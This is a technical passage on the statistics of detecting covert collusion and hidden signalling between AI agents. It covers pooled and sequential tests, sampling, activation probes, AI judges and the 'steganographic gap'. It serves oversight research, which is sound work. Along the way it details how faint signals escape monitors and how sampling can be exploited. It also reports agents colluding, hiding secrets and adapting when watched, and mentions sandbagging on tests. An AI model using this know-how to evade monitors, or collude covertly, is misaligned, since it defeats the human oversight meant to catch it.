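Even a monitor with a perfect baseline has to choose how much text to include in each test. Suppose it tests one 2,000-token transcript from the running example, without the key and at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent. The nudge shifts the best test's score by only 0.034 standard deviations, so the test's power is about 0.11 percent. Out of 16,000 such transcripts, the monitor would flag about 18 if they all carried the signal and 16 if none did, and either count would typically vary by about four by chance.

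A monitor gets a very different result from the same transcripts if it adds up their scores and makes one decision about all of them, as Ker's pooled steganalysis does for images.

| Transcripts pooled | Tokens | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 0.11% |
| 100 | 200,000 | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 2 million | 2.3% |
| 5,000 | 10 million | 25% |
| 16,000 | 32 million | 90% |

At 5,000 tokens a day, one pair of agents would take nearly 18 years to write 32 million tokens. To detect a signal this faint, the platform would have to pool text from many pairs, which has drawbacks.

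### Messages split across sessions

Ghanem warns that current monitoring methods largely miss a message that a sender spreads over several sessions, because they reset their estimates at each session boundary. The paper's result tables contain placeholders, so only theory supports the warning.

The theory starts from a "detectability ceiling", which is the earlier bound from Pinsker's inequality, power ≤ α + √(ε / 2), where ε is the relative entropy between honest and colluding records. Ghanem's example is that colluders can keep a monitor's power within 5 percentage points of its false-positive rate by holding ε to 0.005 nats per decision. (A nat is the unit of relative entropy when the logarithms are natural ones.)

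The example is correct if "decision" means the monitor's single verdict on everything it has read, but badly misleading if it means each choice the agents make. Over 1,000 independent choices, 0.005 nats each adds up to 5 nats, and √(5 / 2) is 1.58. The ceiling passes 100 percent after about 400 choices, and from then on it no longer limits the monitor. If the 5 nats come from many small shifts, the best test has a power of about 80 percent at a false-positive rate of 1 percent, and 53 percent at 0.1 percent. To keep the monitor within 5 points of chance over all 1,000 choices, the agents would have to cut the relative entropy of each one to 0.000005 nats.

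If each of the 1,000 choices falls in a different session, a monitor that tests every session separately at the 0.1 percent significance level has a power of about 0.14 percent per test, compared with 53 percent for one pooled test.

Ghanem also proposes a "frontier", a rate of hidden bits per round below which no monitor does better than chance. Under the square root law, that rate falls towards zero for any imperfect hiding method as the record grows, so a frontier is meaningful only for a stated length of record.

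### What the platform has to keep

To pool sessions, the platform has to know which ones belong together. Ghanem suggests keeping a summary of each agent's behaviour and linking the summaries through stable agent identifiers. If agents can take a new identity for every session, the platform can only test transcripts one at a time. Wrong links also weaken the test. If half the sessions filed under a colluding pair belong to honest agents, the average signal halves and the pooled test needs four times as much text.

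The summaries can be very small. For the keyless test, the platform needs only each pair's total score and the variance expected from chance, and it can add totals from different days together. *Efficient Online LLM Watermark Detection via Rao-Blackwellized E-Processes* (2026) similarly develops watermark detectors that can update their evidence token by token without storing past scores.

But a total is useful only for the test it was computed for. If the platform later finds a key, suspects a particular set of words, or wants to compare one agent's messages with another's bids, it will need the original text, and the prompts and settings to recompute the honest probabilities. The messages take up little space, since a year of the procurement pair's correspondence is under ten megabytes.

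### Reading only part of the traffic

If the monitor scores a random fraction f of the text, it collects evidence at f times the full rate, so the agents write 1/f times as much before it has enough. In the running example, reading a tenth of the text raises the amount the agents write by that point from 32 million tokens to 320 million, of which the monitor still reads 32 million.

Ghanem's partial-observation lemma states the same relation as a limit. A monitor that sees a fraction ρ of the colluders' messages has at most ρε of the relative entropy, so

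power ≤ α + √(ρε / 2)

The lemma assumes that each message adds its own share of evidence. When messages are correlated, its formula can understate or overstate what the monitor learns. If honest and colluding agents both send every message twice, a monitor that reads one copy of each has all the evidence, but the lemma allows it only half. With the two matched coins described earlier, the formula overstates what the monitor learns, because one coin alone reveals nothing. Ghanem argues that positive correlation leads the formula to overstate, which would mean the limit still holds, but the duplicated messages are a counterexample.

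That second case matters for any test that compares two agents. If the platform samples each agent's transcripts independently, it gets both sides of an exchange with probability f², which is only 1 percent at a sampling rate of 10 percent. Detecting a correlation of 0.053 half the time took about 3,400 shared rounds with full records, and would take about 340,000 at that sampling rate. If the platform instead chooses 10 percent of rounds at random and keeps every transcript from them, it needs about 34,000. If a message on Monday affects a bid on Friday, the sampled period has to include both days.

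A platform that can read only a small share of the text also catches more colluders by reading everything from a few pairs than by reading part of every pair's text. Suppose every pair writes 32 million tokens during an audit and the platform can read a tenth of the total. If it reads a tenth of each pair's text, it has a 4.4 percent chance of catching any given colluding pair. If it picks a tenth of the pairs and reads all their text, the chance is 9 percent (a 10 percent chance of picking the pair, times a 90 percent chance of detecting the collusion once it does), and it raises a tenth as many false alarms. Once the platform can read more than about 37 percent of the text, it catches more colluders by reading part of every pair's text.

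The monitor must choose unpredictably which messages to read, because a sender that knows which ones the monitor skips can put its signal in them. Sampling single tokens saves less work than it seems to, since the honest probability of a token depends on all the text before it. But the monitor can skip steps where the model had no real choice, because they contain no signal.

### When to pool and when to test separately

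The keyless test can pool text from many pairs because a fresh split slightly flattens the distribution whatever the key is, so signals from different pairs add up. If each pair favoured its own fixed set of words, pooling raw word counts would not work, and the monitor would have to compute a chi-square total for each pair and add the totals.

Pooling transcripts can dilute the signal. If only a fraction π of the pooled text carries the signal, the average effect is multiplied by π while the noise stays the same. The signal-to-noise ratio per token is multiplied by π², so the test needs 1/π² times as much text. If 1 percent of the text carries the signal, the test needs 10,000 times as much text, or 320 billion tokens in the running example, and a baseline that is 100 times more accurate.

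Testing many pairs separately requires comparatively little extra text. A platform with 1,000 agents has 499,500 pairs. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 0.1 percent, it must test each pair at a false-alarm rate of about two in a billion, which raises the threshold from 3.09 standard deviations to 5.88. At 90 percent power, each pair then needs 2.7 times as much text as a single test would, or 87 million tokens. If the platform accepts a 1 percent chance of any false alarm, the factor is 2.4.

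Most of the extra data is needed for the first few tests. Lazzeroni and Ray (2010), in *The cost of large numbers of hypothesis tests*, calculated that at a 5 percent false-positive rate and 80 percent power, ten tests need 70 percent more data than one, but ten million need only 13 percent more than one million. Their factor for 500,000 tests is 4.8, higher than 2.7 because their baseline, a single test at 5 percent, has a much lower threshold.

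Some platforms won't need to test every pair of agents. *Beyond the Transcript* (2026) simulated auctions with up to 100 bidders and reports that watching every scheduled exchange between cartel members meant monitoring at most 0.202 percent of the possible sender-receiver pairs, or about 20 out of 9,900. A real overseer would not have this schedule, but it can at least leave out pairs of agents that never have contact.

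The better approach depends on how many pairs collude. For 1,000 pairs that each write the same amount, the table shows how much text each approach needs per pair for a 90 percent chance of detecting that someone is colluding, with an overall false-positive rate of 0.1 percent.

| Colluding pairs out of 1,000 | Tokens per pair, tested separately | Tokens per pair, pooled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 million | 32 billion |
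| 10 | 26 million | 320 million |
| 100 | 13 million | 3.2 million |
| 1,000 | 6 million | 32,000 |

The two methods are about equal when 44 pairs collude. As a rule of thumb, the platform should pool the pairs when the number colluding is clearly above the square root of the total (about 32 here), and test them separately when it is clearly below. For example, a platform should pool if it suspects that a widely used model is signalling in all its deployments, but test each pair separately if it is looking for a single bidding ring.

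A pooled alarm also gives the platform less to act on, because it indicates that some of the 1,000 pairs are colluding but not which ones.

### False alarms at scale

Suppose ten of the 499,500 pairs collude and the platform tests every pair at a 0.1 percent significance level, without correcting for the number of tests. With 90 percent power, it catches nine of the ten but also flags about 500 honest pairs, so fewer than 2 percent of its alarms are real. With the stricter threshold, it would still catch nine and would almost certainly flag no honest pairs, provided each pair had supplied the 87 million tokens.

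An alarm on a single 2,000-token transcript provides almost no evidence that the transcript carries the signal. If 1 percent of all transcripts carry it, then 1.1 percent of flagged transcripts do.

Computer security has the same problem. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) considers a small network that logs a million records a day and has two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even a detector that never missed an intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At one in 1,000, about 2 percent would be real. Axelsson cites research on power stations and factories suggesting that operators stop trusting an alarm well before half its warnings are false.

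A platform that can investigate the pairs it flags may not need to rule out every false alarm. It could use the Benjamini-Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged pairs. This allows a lower threshold when many pairs collude, but only slightly lower when few do.

### Higher criticism for a few weak signals

Sometimes there are too few colluders to move the pooled average, and none stands out enough for a separate test to catch. The statistician John Tukey described the basic idea for handling this situation in class notes from 1976. He proposed testing whether the number of significant results is larger than chance would explain, and called this "higher criticism". In his example, a psychologist runs 250 tests and finds 11 significant at the 5 percent level, but chance alone would produce an average of 12.5.

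Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, turned the idea into a general test. If F(t) is the fraction of n tests with a p-value of t or less, their statistic is

HC = max over t of √n · [F(t) − t] / √(t(1 − t))

where t runs from 0 up to a chosen limit. For each cut-off, the formula measures how many standard deviations the number of significant tests lies above expectation, and HC takes the largest result. Among honest pairs it typically comes to about √(2 ln ln n), or 2.3 for a million tests.

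Donoho and Jin simulated a million tests in which 1,000 had scores averaging 2.04 standard deviations instead of zero. In the running example, a colluding pair would reach that score after about 7 million tokens, and 1,400 agents would form roughly a million pairs. If 1,000 of those pairs colluded, the average of all the scores would be only 2.0 standard deviations above expectation. Testing each pair separately, with an overall false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, would have about a 4 percent chance of flagging any colluding pair. Counting the scores above 3.5 would give stronger evidence. Chance would produce about 233 of them and the colluding pairs would add about 71, putting the total 4.7 standard deviations above the count expected by chance.

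The test's detection boundary depends on how rare and how strong the signals are. Let a fraction n^(−β) of the tests carry a signal with an average score of √(2r ln n). As n grows, detection becomes certain if

r > β − ½, for β between ½ and ¾

r > (1 − √(1 − β))², for β between ¾ and 1

Below the boundary, every test does no better than guessing. With 100 colluding pairs in a million, β is ⅔, so r must exceed ⅙, or an average score of about 2.1 standard deviations. Higher criticism works everywhere above the boundary and doesn't require β or r as inputs. Separate tests with a strict threshold follow the second formula for all β, so they match higher criticism when β is above ¾ and do worse below it. Fisher's method, a standard way to pool p-values, fails whenever β is above ½. For a million pairs, these limits suggest pooling if more than about 1,000 pairs collude, higher criticism for roughly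 30 to 1,000, and separate tests for fewer.

Donoho and Jin suggest that their method could be used to detect covert radio signals, where a few unknown frequencies carry slightly more power than the rest. Cai and Wu showed in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* (2012) that the method remains optimal for many kinds of non-normal data.

The boundary describes very large numbers of tests, and Donoho and Jin caution that the number required close to it can be enormous. The method depends on accurate p-values. If the monitor underestimates the honest variation in scores by 2 percent, honest pairs alone produce about 68 extra scores above 3.5, nearly as many as the 1,000 colluders did. The method also assumes that the tests are independent, but each of 1,000 agents belongs to 999 pairs, so one honest agent with unusual habits can raise many scores at once.

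### Finding when the signalling happened

Dilution also occurs over time. If a pair signals in only one month of a year's logs, a test of the whole year needs 144 times as much text as it would if they had signalled throughout.

A scan statistic deals with this by testing every possible stretch of the record. For daily scores Y with a standard deviation of 1, it is

M = max over all start and end days of |sum of Y over the stretch| / √(length of the stretch)

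A record of 1,000 days contains 500,500 stretches, and most of them overlap. Chan and Walther (2011), in *Detection with the scan and the average likelihood ratio*, showed that a signal filling a small fraction w of the record is detectable if its total strength, in standard deviations over its own stretch, exceeds about √(2 ln(1/w)). In a record of n days, the plain scan needs √(2 ln n) whatever the signal's length, because it uses one threshold for all stretches and the many very short ones produce large values by chance. If a pair colludes for 100 days out of 1,000, the best possible threshold is about 2.1 and the plain scan's is 3.7, so the plain scan needs three times as much evidence, measured by squared strength.

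Chan and Walther describe several remedies. The monitor can subtract a penalty of √(2 ln(en / length)) from each stretch's score, where e is about 2.718, which makes the scores of short and long stretches comparable. It can also average the likelihood ratios over a well-chosen subset of stretches instead of taking the maximum. This detects signals of any length at the best possible threshold, and its computing time grows only slightly faster than the length of the record.

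If the monitor doesn't know how honest scores vary, it can use the permutation and rank-based scans in *Distribution-Free Detection of Structured Anomalies* (2015). Shuffling the days, for example, shows how large M would be if timing didn't matter. But these scans compare parts of the record only with each other, so they cannot find a pair that has signalled evenly from the first day to the last.

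A scan looks back over stored logs. To notice collusion soon after it starts, a platform can use a cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM. It keeps one running number, W, and updates it with each new observation:

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ln[P₁(xₙ) / P₀(xₙ)])

Here P₀ is the honest distribution and P₁ the colluding one. Honest text lowers W and colluding text raises it, and an alarm goes off when W crosses a threshold. Since W never falls below zero, later collusion does not have to offset years of honest behaviour before it triggers the alarm.

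*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with 500 observations of random noise, followed by noise whose average is 0.1 standard deviations higher. The change is invisible in a plot of the data. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM raised an alarm 60 observations after the change, though it would typically take a few hundred. With a threshold of 1, it raised a false alarm at observation 112.

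The usual measure of false alarms for such a test is the average run length, the average time until it flags an honest source. For a long run length L, the average delay before CUSUM detects a real change is about

delay ≈ ln L / D

where D is the relative entropy of P₁ from P₀ per observation. Xie and colleagues report that no test with the same run length can have a much shorter worst-case delay when L is large.

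Suppose a platform watches 1,000 pairs and will tolerate one false alarm a year. Each pair then needs an average run length of 1,000 years, or 365,000 days, and ln 365,000 is 12.8. The agent with the imperfect imitation, whose error per token matched the 51 percent coin, provides 0.0002 nats of evidence per token, or about 1 nat a day. CUSUM would catch it after about 13 days. The nudge of 0.05 provides only 0.0015 nats a day to a monitor without the key, so detection would take thousands of days.

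### Checking the evidence every day

An ordinary test keeps its false-positive rate only if the monitor chooses the amount of text in advance and tests it once. A monitor that applies a test with a 5 percent false-positive rate at ten evenly spaced points in a growing record will flag about 19 percent of honest pairs, and one that never stops checking will eventually flag all of them. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) traces warnings about this practice back to the 1940s and cites a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists, in which 56 percent admitted deciding whether to collect more data after checking if their results were significant.

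Their alternative treats a test as a series of bets against honesty. The monitor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets all of it on each new token, at odds that are fair if the agents are honest. The best bet, when the monitor knows both distributions, pays the likelihood ratio P₁(x) / P₀(x). Its wealth after n tokens is the product of these ratios. This wealth is an example of an e-process, a quantity whose expected value never exceeds 1 under honesty, whenever the monitor decides to stop. Ville's inequality then guarantees that

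P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

The monitor can therefore check its wealth after every token and raise an alarm if it reaches 1,000, with at most a 0.1 percent chance of ever accusing an honest pair.

In the running example, a keyless monitor that knows the size of the nudge would reach 1,000 after 23 million tokens on average, and within 40 million in 90 percent of cases. A single test planned in advance needs 32 million for the same power. Continuous checking needs about a quarter more text in the slower cases, but usually gives an earlier answer. If the monitor doesn't know the size of the nudge, it can divide its money among bets on several possible sizes. The threshold of 1/α can also be stricter than necessary. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that a monitor that commits to a final date can sometimes use a lower threshold.

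*Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes* (Su, Wang and Zhao, 2026) applies this method to watermarks, with a detector that holds the key. It proves that for any watermark that leaves the output distribution unchanged, the relative entropy available to such a detector equals the entropy of the next token. That is 1.3 nats per token in the running example, so with ideal bets the detector's wealth could pass 1,000 after about six tokens. A monitor without the key would gain nothing on average, however many tokens it bet on. Real detectors need more than six tokens even with the key, because they usually don't know the model's probabilities.

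Ville's guarantee limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, while CUSUM's average run length limits only how often false alarms occur on average. A test that flagged half of all honest pairs on the first day and the other half after 2,000 years would still have an average run length of 1,000 years. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) analyses a running score, called an e-detector, that rules this out. If the alarm threshold is b, the chance of a false alarm by time t is at most t/b. With b set to 365,000 days, an honest pair has at most a 0.1 percent chance of being flagged in its first year.

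Ramdas also shows that the limit can be counted in samples instead of calendar days. A platform that reads each pair's messages on one day in ten can therefore lower b tenfold, to 36,500, and keep the same yearly guarantee. Lowering b only slightly offsets the delay from reading less. Catching the imitating agent would take about 10.5 days of sampled text instead of 13, but collecting that text would take 105 days.

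## What tested monitors catch

The text lengths calculated so far are for ideal tests. Researchers have built monitors for AI agents and tested them on simulated collusion, where the signals were much stronger than a nudge of 0.05. Some monitors check what agents write and do, some check the activity inside their models, and some measure how much a message helps the agent that receives it.

Most results are reported as an AUROC, which can be high even for a weak monitor. AUROC is the average detection rate over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100 percent, and no platform could tolerate most of those rates. In the running example, the best test without the key has an AUROC of 0.96 after 10 million tokens, but it catches only 25 percent of colluding pairs at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, and 54 percent at 1 percent.

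### Reading messages and watching behaviour

According to Mohsin and Rahman, Om Tailor's *Audit the Whisper* (2025) combines text-based tests into one sequential test across repeated runs with fixed groups of agents. Like Ghanem's framework, it uses no information from inside the models. Adding up evidence over many runs is the right approach to a thin signal, but it works only if at least one of the tests responds to that signal.

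A monitor can also compute a text's perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts it. *Kolmogorov Complexity Bounds for LLM Steganography and a Perplexity-Based Detection Proxy* (Shportko, 2026) uses a version called the Binoculars score, originally developed to detect AI-written text. The score divides the text's log-perplexity under one model by a second quantity, computed with a sister model, that adjusts for topics on which any text is hard to predict.

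In Shportko's test, a language model rewrote 300 short passages so that each sentence hinted at one of eight colours, encoding 3 bits per sentence. A separate model identified 95.7 percent of the colours. The encoded passages scored 1.649 on average, and paraphrases of the same passages scored 1.338. Chance would produce a difference this large, 5.1 standard errors, less than once in a million tries.

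The averages differ, but a monitor has to pick out individual passages or pairs of agents. Paraphrasing lowered the score in only 63.3 percent of cases. If the scores were normally distributed, the published averages and standard deviations would give an AUROC of about 0.59. Pooling passages would help, but a test that compared each passage with its paraphrase would need about 220 passages to reach 90 percent power at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent. By then, the agents could have exchanged some 2,300 bits. The experiment also included no ordinary text for comparison. If paraphrasing lowers the score of honest passages too, a fall in the score is not evidence of a hidden message.

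Shportko also offers a theorem, which holds that hiding a message must make a text more complex:

K(encoded text) ≥ K(original text) + K(message) − O(log n)

K is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the text, and n is the combined length of the two texts. The theorem assumes that the original text can be rebuilt from the encoded text. An agent that signals through its random draws has no original text to rebuild. Its honest output already contains 1.9 bits of randomness per token in the running example, and a hidden message replaces some of those bits without adding to them. The proof also contains an invalid step, from being able to rebuild a text from its meaning to being able to rebuild the meaning from the text.

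Perplexity is still worth measuring, because in the running example, adding up each token's surprisal under the exact honest probabilities is equivalent to the best test without the key. But with a fresh split at every step, the nudge raises the average surprisal only from 1.302 to 1.303 nats per token, so even this ideal version needs 32 million tokens. A detector that relies on some other model's probabilities has a less accurate baseline and may never succeed.

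AI judges read messages much as a human reviewer would. Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, tested them on 40 four-player blackjack games. In 20 of the games, one player tracked the cards and used small talk to tell a partner when to bet heavily. Each pair made up its own code. The other 20 games were honest.

| Judge | What the judge received | Colluding games flagged | Honest games flagged |
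|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | General instructions | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Qwen3-32B | A description of the threat | 3 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | The description and examples from similar games | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | General instructions | 20 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | A description of the threat | 19 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | The description and examples from similar games | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Examples of collusion in committees | 11 | 0 |

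The stronger judge made no errors once it knew what kind of scheme to expect and had seen examples. But each message encoded which of three ranges the card count was in, which is up to 1.6 bits, so a single game contained several complete signals. In the running example, one bit takes about 150 messages, so a judge that reads one conversation at a time will not have enough evidence, however capable it is.

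The players' bets also gave evidence of coordination, but only when averaged over many games. The partner's bets had an average correlation of 0.42 with the card count, while the other players' bets had almost none. Chance alone produces correlations of about 0.4 in either direction over a game of eight hands, so a typical game is weak evidence. Averaging over 20 games reduces the chance variation to about 0.09, which puts the result more than four standard deviations from zero. A test like this needs no access to the models, and it works however thinly the players spread their messages. But the monitor has to know which quantity the bets should follow, and the test can't distinguish a colluding partner from an honest player who counts cards independently.

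### Probing the models' activations

A probe is a small classifier that works on a model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. Rose and colleagues trained theirs on simulated committee meetings from NARCBench, a benchmark they built to test collusion monitors. Four agents play each of its 50 committee scenarios twice, once honestly and once with two of them colluding. The colluders receive secret instructions to push for one option and can plan in a private channel first. The researchers discarded the runs in which the colluders did not follow through, which left 36 for training.

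Training finds the direction in the space of activations that best separates colluders from honest agents. An agent's score measures how far its activations point in that direction:

score = z · d

where z holds the agent's activations, rescaled to a common range, and d is the direction. The monitor then has to reach one verdict about the whole group. Suppose the four agents score 2.4, 2.0, 0.3 and −0.1. A method called Peak Suspicion takes the highest score, 2.4. Deception Split takes the average of the top two minus the average of the bottom two, which is 2.2 − 0.1 = 2.1. It works best when exactly two of the four collude. Rose and colleagues tried three more methods, one based on the spread of the scores, one on the agents' full activations sorted by score, and one on how similar the agents' activations are to each other.

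They then applied the probes, without retraining, to the blackjack games and to six other kinds of task, including code review and stock picking. The table shows the AUROC of the best method for each model, chosen after the results were known.

| Model | Six other kinds of task | Blackjack |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.86 | 1.00 |
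| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.72 | 0.99 |

No method was best throughout. This fits the theory, since no known test is the most powerful for every group size and signal strength.

At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the best method on Llama-3.1 70B caught all the colluding blackjack games but only 38 percent of the collusion in the other tasks. Mohsin and Rahman reanalysed the activations Rose and colleagues had released, pooled the six kinds of task, and got lower figures. The best method for each model had an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.85 and a recall of 17 to 23 percent. Such low recall is typical for an AUROC in that range, which would give a recall of 12 to 19 percent if honest and colluding groups had normally distributed scores with the same spread.

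These recall figures are all imprecise because the researchers had few honest runs, at most 36 for the six tasks and 20 for blackjack. A monitor that raises no false alarms in 20 honest games could still wrongly flag up to 14 percent of honest games in the long run.

### Detecting an instruction or a decision

The colluders in NARCBench had all received an instruction to collude, and the honest agents had not. A probe could therefore do well just by detecting the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman tested this by adding agents that received the same instruction and a note saying they had decided not to take part. These agents refused in the private channel. A probe built using NARCBench's method had an AUROC of 0.46 for separating colluders from refusers, slightly worse than chance. A second published detector, AcMAS, looks for agents whose activations differ from normal. In Mohsin and Rahman's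 reconstruction, it flagged 88 percent of colluders and 85 percent of refusers.

Letting a monitor see the final vote can also inflate its results, because it can flag any group in which someone voted for the colluders' option. This rule has an AUROC of 0.99 and uses no AI. Mohsin and Rahman therefore scored every monitor before the vote, on 1,000 attempts at collusion and 1,900 other discussions that included agents that refused to collude and agents coordinating for honest reasons.

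| Monitor | AUROC | Recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier that counts words | 0.68 | 20% |
| Fine-tuned text classifier | 0.72 | 18% |
| AI judge (Mistral-Small-24B) | 0.67 | 25% |
| Classifier given every agent's public position | 0.68 | 5% |
| NARCBench probe | 0.76 | 7% |
| Probe trained with refusers among the honest examples | 0.99 | 86% |
| Probe trained on agents' free choices | 0.91 | 45% |

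The NARCBench probe has a higher AUROC than the word-counting classifier but catches about a third as many attempts.

The text monitors had little evidence to work with. In 57 percent of attempts, no colluder publicly argued for the chosen option before the vote. Monitors that interpreted the text more accurately would not have caught many more attempts, since a classifier given every agent's public position in every round caught only 5 percent.

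The strongest probe caught 86 percent, but this is the detector mentioned earlier, whose AUROC for distinguishing colluders from refusers fell from 1.00 to 0.61 without the instruction. The drop was smaller on a code-review task and on two other models, where the AUROC was still 0.75 to 0.80. The probe also flagged 59 percent of the groups whose members had received the instruction but neither made a private deal nor voted as instructed.

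Mohsin and Rahman did find signs of the decision to collude. They gave another set of agents the instruction and let each one choose whether to follow it, so colluders and refusers had seen the same prompt. A probe trained on these choices still separated colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 0.73 after the instruction was gone. When used as a monitor, the best version of the probe caught 45 percent of collusion attempts. More training examples did not improve it, and its worst false alarms came from agents that had coordinated in private for honest reasons.

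Probes also worked when no prompt mentioned the colluders' goal. Mohsin and Rahman fine-tuned one copy of a model on colluders' replies and another on honest coordinators' replies, then gave both the same honest instructions. The strongest probe separated the two with an AUROC of 0.995. It did nearly as well on messages written before any colluder had publicly argued for the chosen option. But the probe may have detected the style of the fine-tuning replies rather than a goal.

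Despite an AUROC of 0.995, the probe raised too many false alarms at the threshold from the earlier tests. It flagged every group with colluding copies, but also 21 percent of the groups with honest ones. The probe trained on free choices flagged no honest groups, but only 14 percent of colluding ones. Performance also changed in other conditions. The false-positive rate rose from 1 to 2.5 percent when the setting changed from committees to code review, and recall fell from 87 to 71 percent when the agents knew that a monitor was reading their activations. If an overseer can get honest runs from the new setting, it can correct much of this by using them to reset the threshold.

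Collusion is harder to detect when nobody instructed the agents to collude. Rose and colleagues tested their probes in a setting where two agents sometimes approved each other's work without being able to check it. Their best method had an AUROC of 0.73, and three of their five methods were at chance. Mohsin and Rahman's probe scored 0.50 on released episodes of uninstructed collusion. A simple word-based classifier reached 0.89 on those episodes because the agents colluded openly.

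### Probes and thin signals

A probe of an agent's activations would have a large advantage over any test of word choices in detecting a thin signal, because its evidence need not weaken as the agent alters its word choices less. If the activations show that the agent is pursuing a hidden goal, they might show it in the first message, whether the agent sends one bit per sentence or one per week. These experiments did not test that, because the committee colluders planned in plain language in a private channel and the blackjack players put a whole signal into each message.

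How much a monitor would learn from probing the model's activations would depend largely on where the nudge comes from. If sampling software applies it after the model computes its scores, the activations depend only on the prompt and the text so far, so probing them gives no evidence of the nudge beyond what is in the text. If the model produces the nudge itself, it has to work out which tokens to favour, and some trace of that calculation must pass through its activations.

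Westphal and colleagues found traces of this kind in models fine-tuned to take a secret from the prompt and hide it in their replies. They trained linear probes to predict the secret from activations in the models' later layers. The probes were up to 33 percent more accurate on the fine-tuned models than on the original ones, even in a control setting where no one could decode the secret from the replies. An overseer could run the same comparison by putting its own secrets in test prompts, but it would need the original model. The models hid 32 bits in 32 tokens, about 7,600 times the rate in the running example, and it is unknown whether a signal as faint as the one in that example would leave a trace that probes could read.

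Averaging a probe's scores over many of an agent's messages reduces random variation but doesn't correct consistent errors. An agent with a confidential brief and an honest reason to coordinate may score high in every message, so its average would wrongly suggest covert coordination. Rose and colleagues propose a betting method for accumulating a probe's evidence over time, but leave testing it to later work.

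Probes also require access to every agent's activations. A company that runs all the agents itself has this access, as does a model developer monitoring its own service. A procurement platform that hosts rival suppliers' agents normally has only their messages and bids.

### Measuring what a message is worth to its reader

Anwar and colleagues propose a test that does not depend on how a message looks. A hidden message is useful only to someone who can decode it, so they measure how much the message improves the decisions of its intended receiver and of an outside reader with similar abilities. The difference is the steganographic gap:

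gap = (receiver's gain from the message) − (outside reader's gain from the message)

The gap is the receiver's gain minus the outside reader's gain. Each gain is a reader's best performance on some task with the message, minus its best performance without it. Dividing the gap by the receiver's gain gives a normalised version, which is 0 if both benefit equally and 1 if only the receiver benefits.

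Suppose a partner agent and an outside reader each predict whether a supplier's next bid will be high or low. Without the supplier's messages, both are right 50 percent of the time. With the messages, the partner agent is right 90 percent of the time and the outside reader 55 percent. The partner agent gains 40 points and the outside reader gains 5, so the gap is 35 points and the normalised gap is 35/40, or 0.875. The outside reader's 5 points come from information that anyone could find in the messages.

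Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on models' written reasoning, so the same model was both sender and receiver. In one experiment, they put a growing share of the words into a simple cipher before showing the reasoning to an outside reader of equal ability, and the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 to 1. In another, they trained models to use code words as they tracked a series of coin flips. The gap was 0.92 when the outside reader could decode none of the code words, 0.29 when it could decode half of them, and close to 0 when it was the same model as the receiver.

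The measure also gave the right answer when information was encoded but not hidden. A model learned to write summaries of loan applications in a positive or negative tone, depending on the applicant's nationality, and then to base its decision on the summary. Any capable reader could recognize the tone. With the summaries, the trained model and an untrained one both predicted about 88 percent of decisions correctly, so the gap was not positive.

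Asking the partner agent to decode a thin signal could take far less text than searching for the signal without the key. If the platform replays 7,600 tokens of correspondence to the partner and asks for the hidden bit, the partner can use the key to answer correctly 99.9 percent of the time, while an outside reader would be right half the time. Ten correct answers in a row from ten separate stretches of correspondence would be strong evidence, because a guesser would manage that only once in 1,024 attempts. The ten trials use 76,000 tokens in total, compared with 32 million for the best test of word choices without the key. The test would work just as well on a message that leaves the distribution of outputs unchanged, which a monitor without the key could not detect from any amount of text.

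But the platform must ask the right question. If the hidden bit is about the next bid and the platform asks about delivery dates, the gap will be zero, however much text it checks. Anwar and colleagues suggest preparing a set of tasks based on known threats. Asking 100 questions instead of one would require little extra text, because 17 correct answers in a row, or about 130,000 tokens, would then be enough.

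The platform must also know the correct answers. For bids, it could use what the supplier later did, but for a secret such as the supplier's lowest acceptable price, it would need the supplier's own records.

Finding a fair outside reader is also difficult. If the reader is less capable than the receiver, it will gain less from an innocent message, and the gap will look like evidence of hidden content. A weak reader can also cause a monitor to miss hidden content. In the cipher experiment, a smaller model gained more than the receiver from lightly encoded reasoning, because it had more to learn from it. Anwar and colleagues recommend comparing several readers of different strength and checking whether the gap persists with the strongest.

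The hardest thing for a platform to obtain is probably a copy of the partner agent, the receiver, that it can question without real consequences. The copy needs the agent's key, private notes and any software the agent uses to add up the nudges. If any of these is missing, the copy may be unable to read the signal, and the gap will be zero even though the real agent can read it. The copy also has to do its best, since an agent that suspects a test could answer badly on purpose. It has to receive the whole correspondence, because a single 50-token message would raise its accuracy on the hidden bit only from 50 to about 60 percent.
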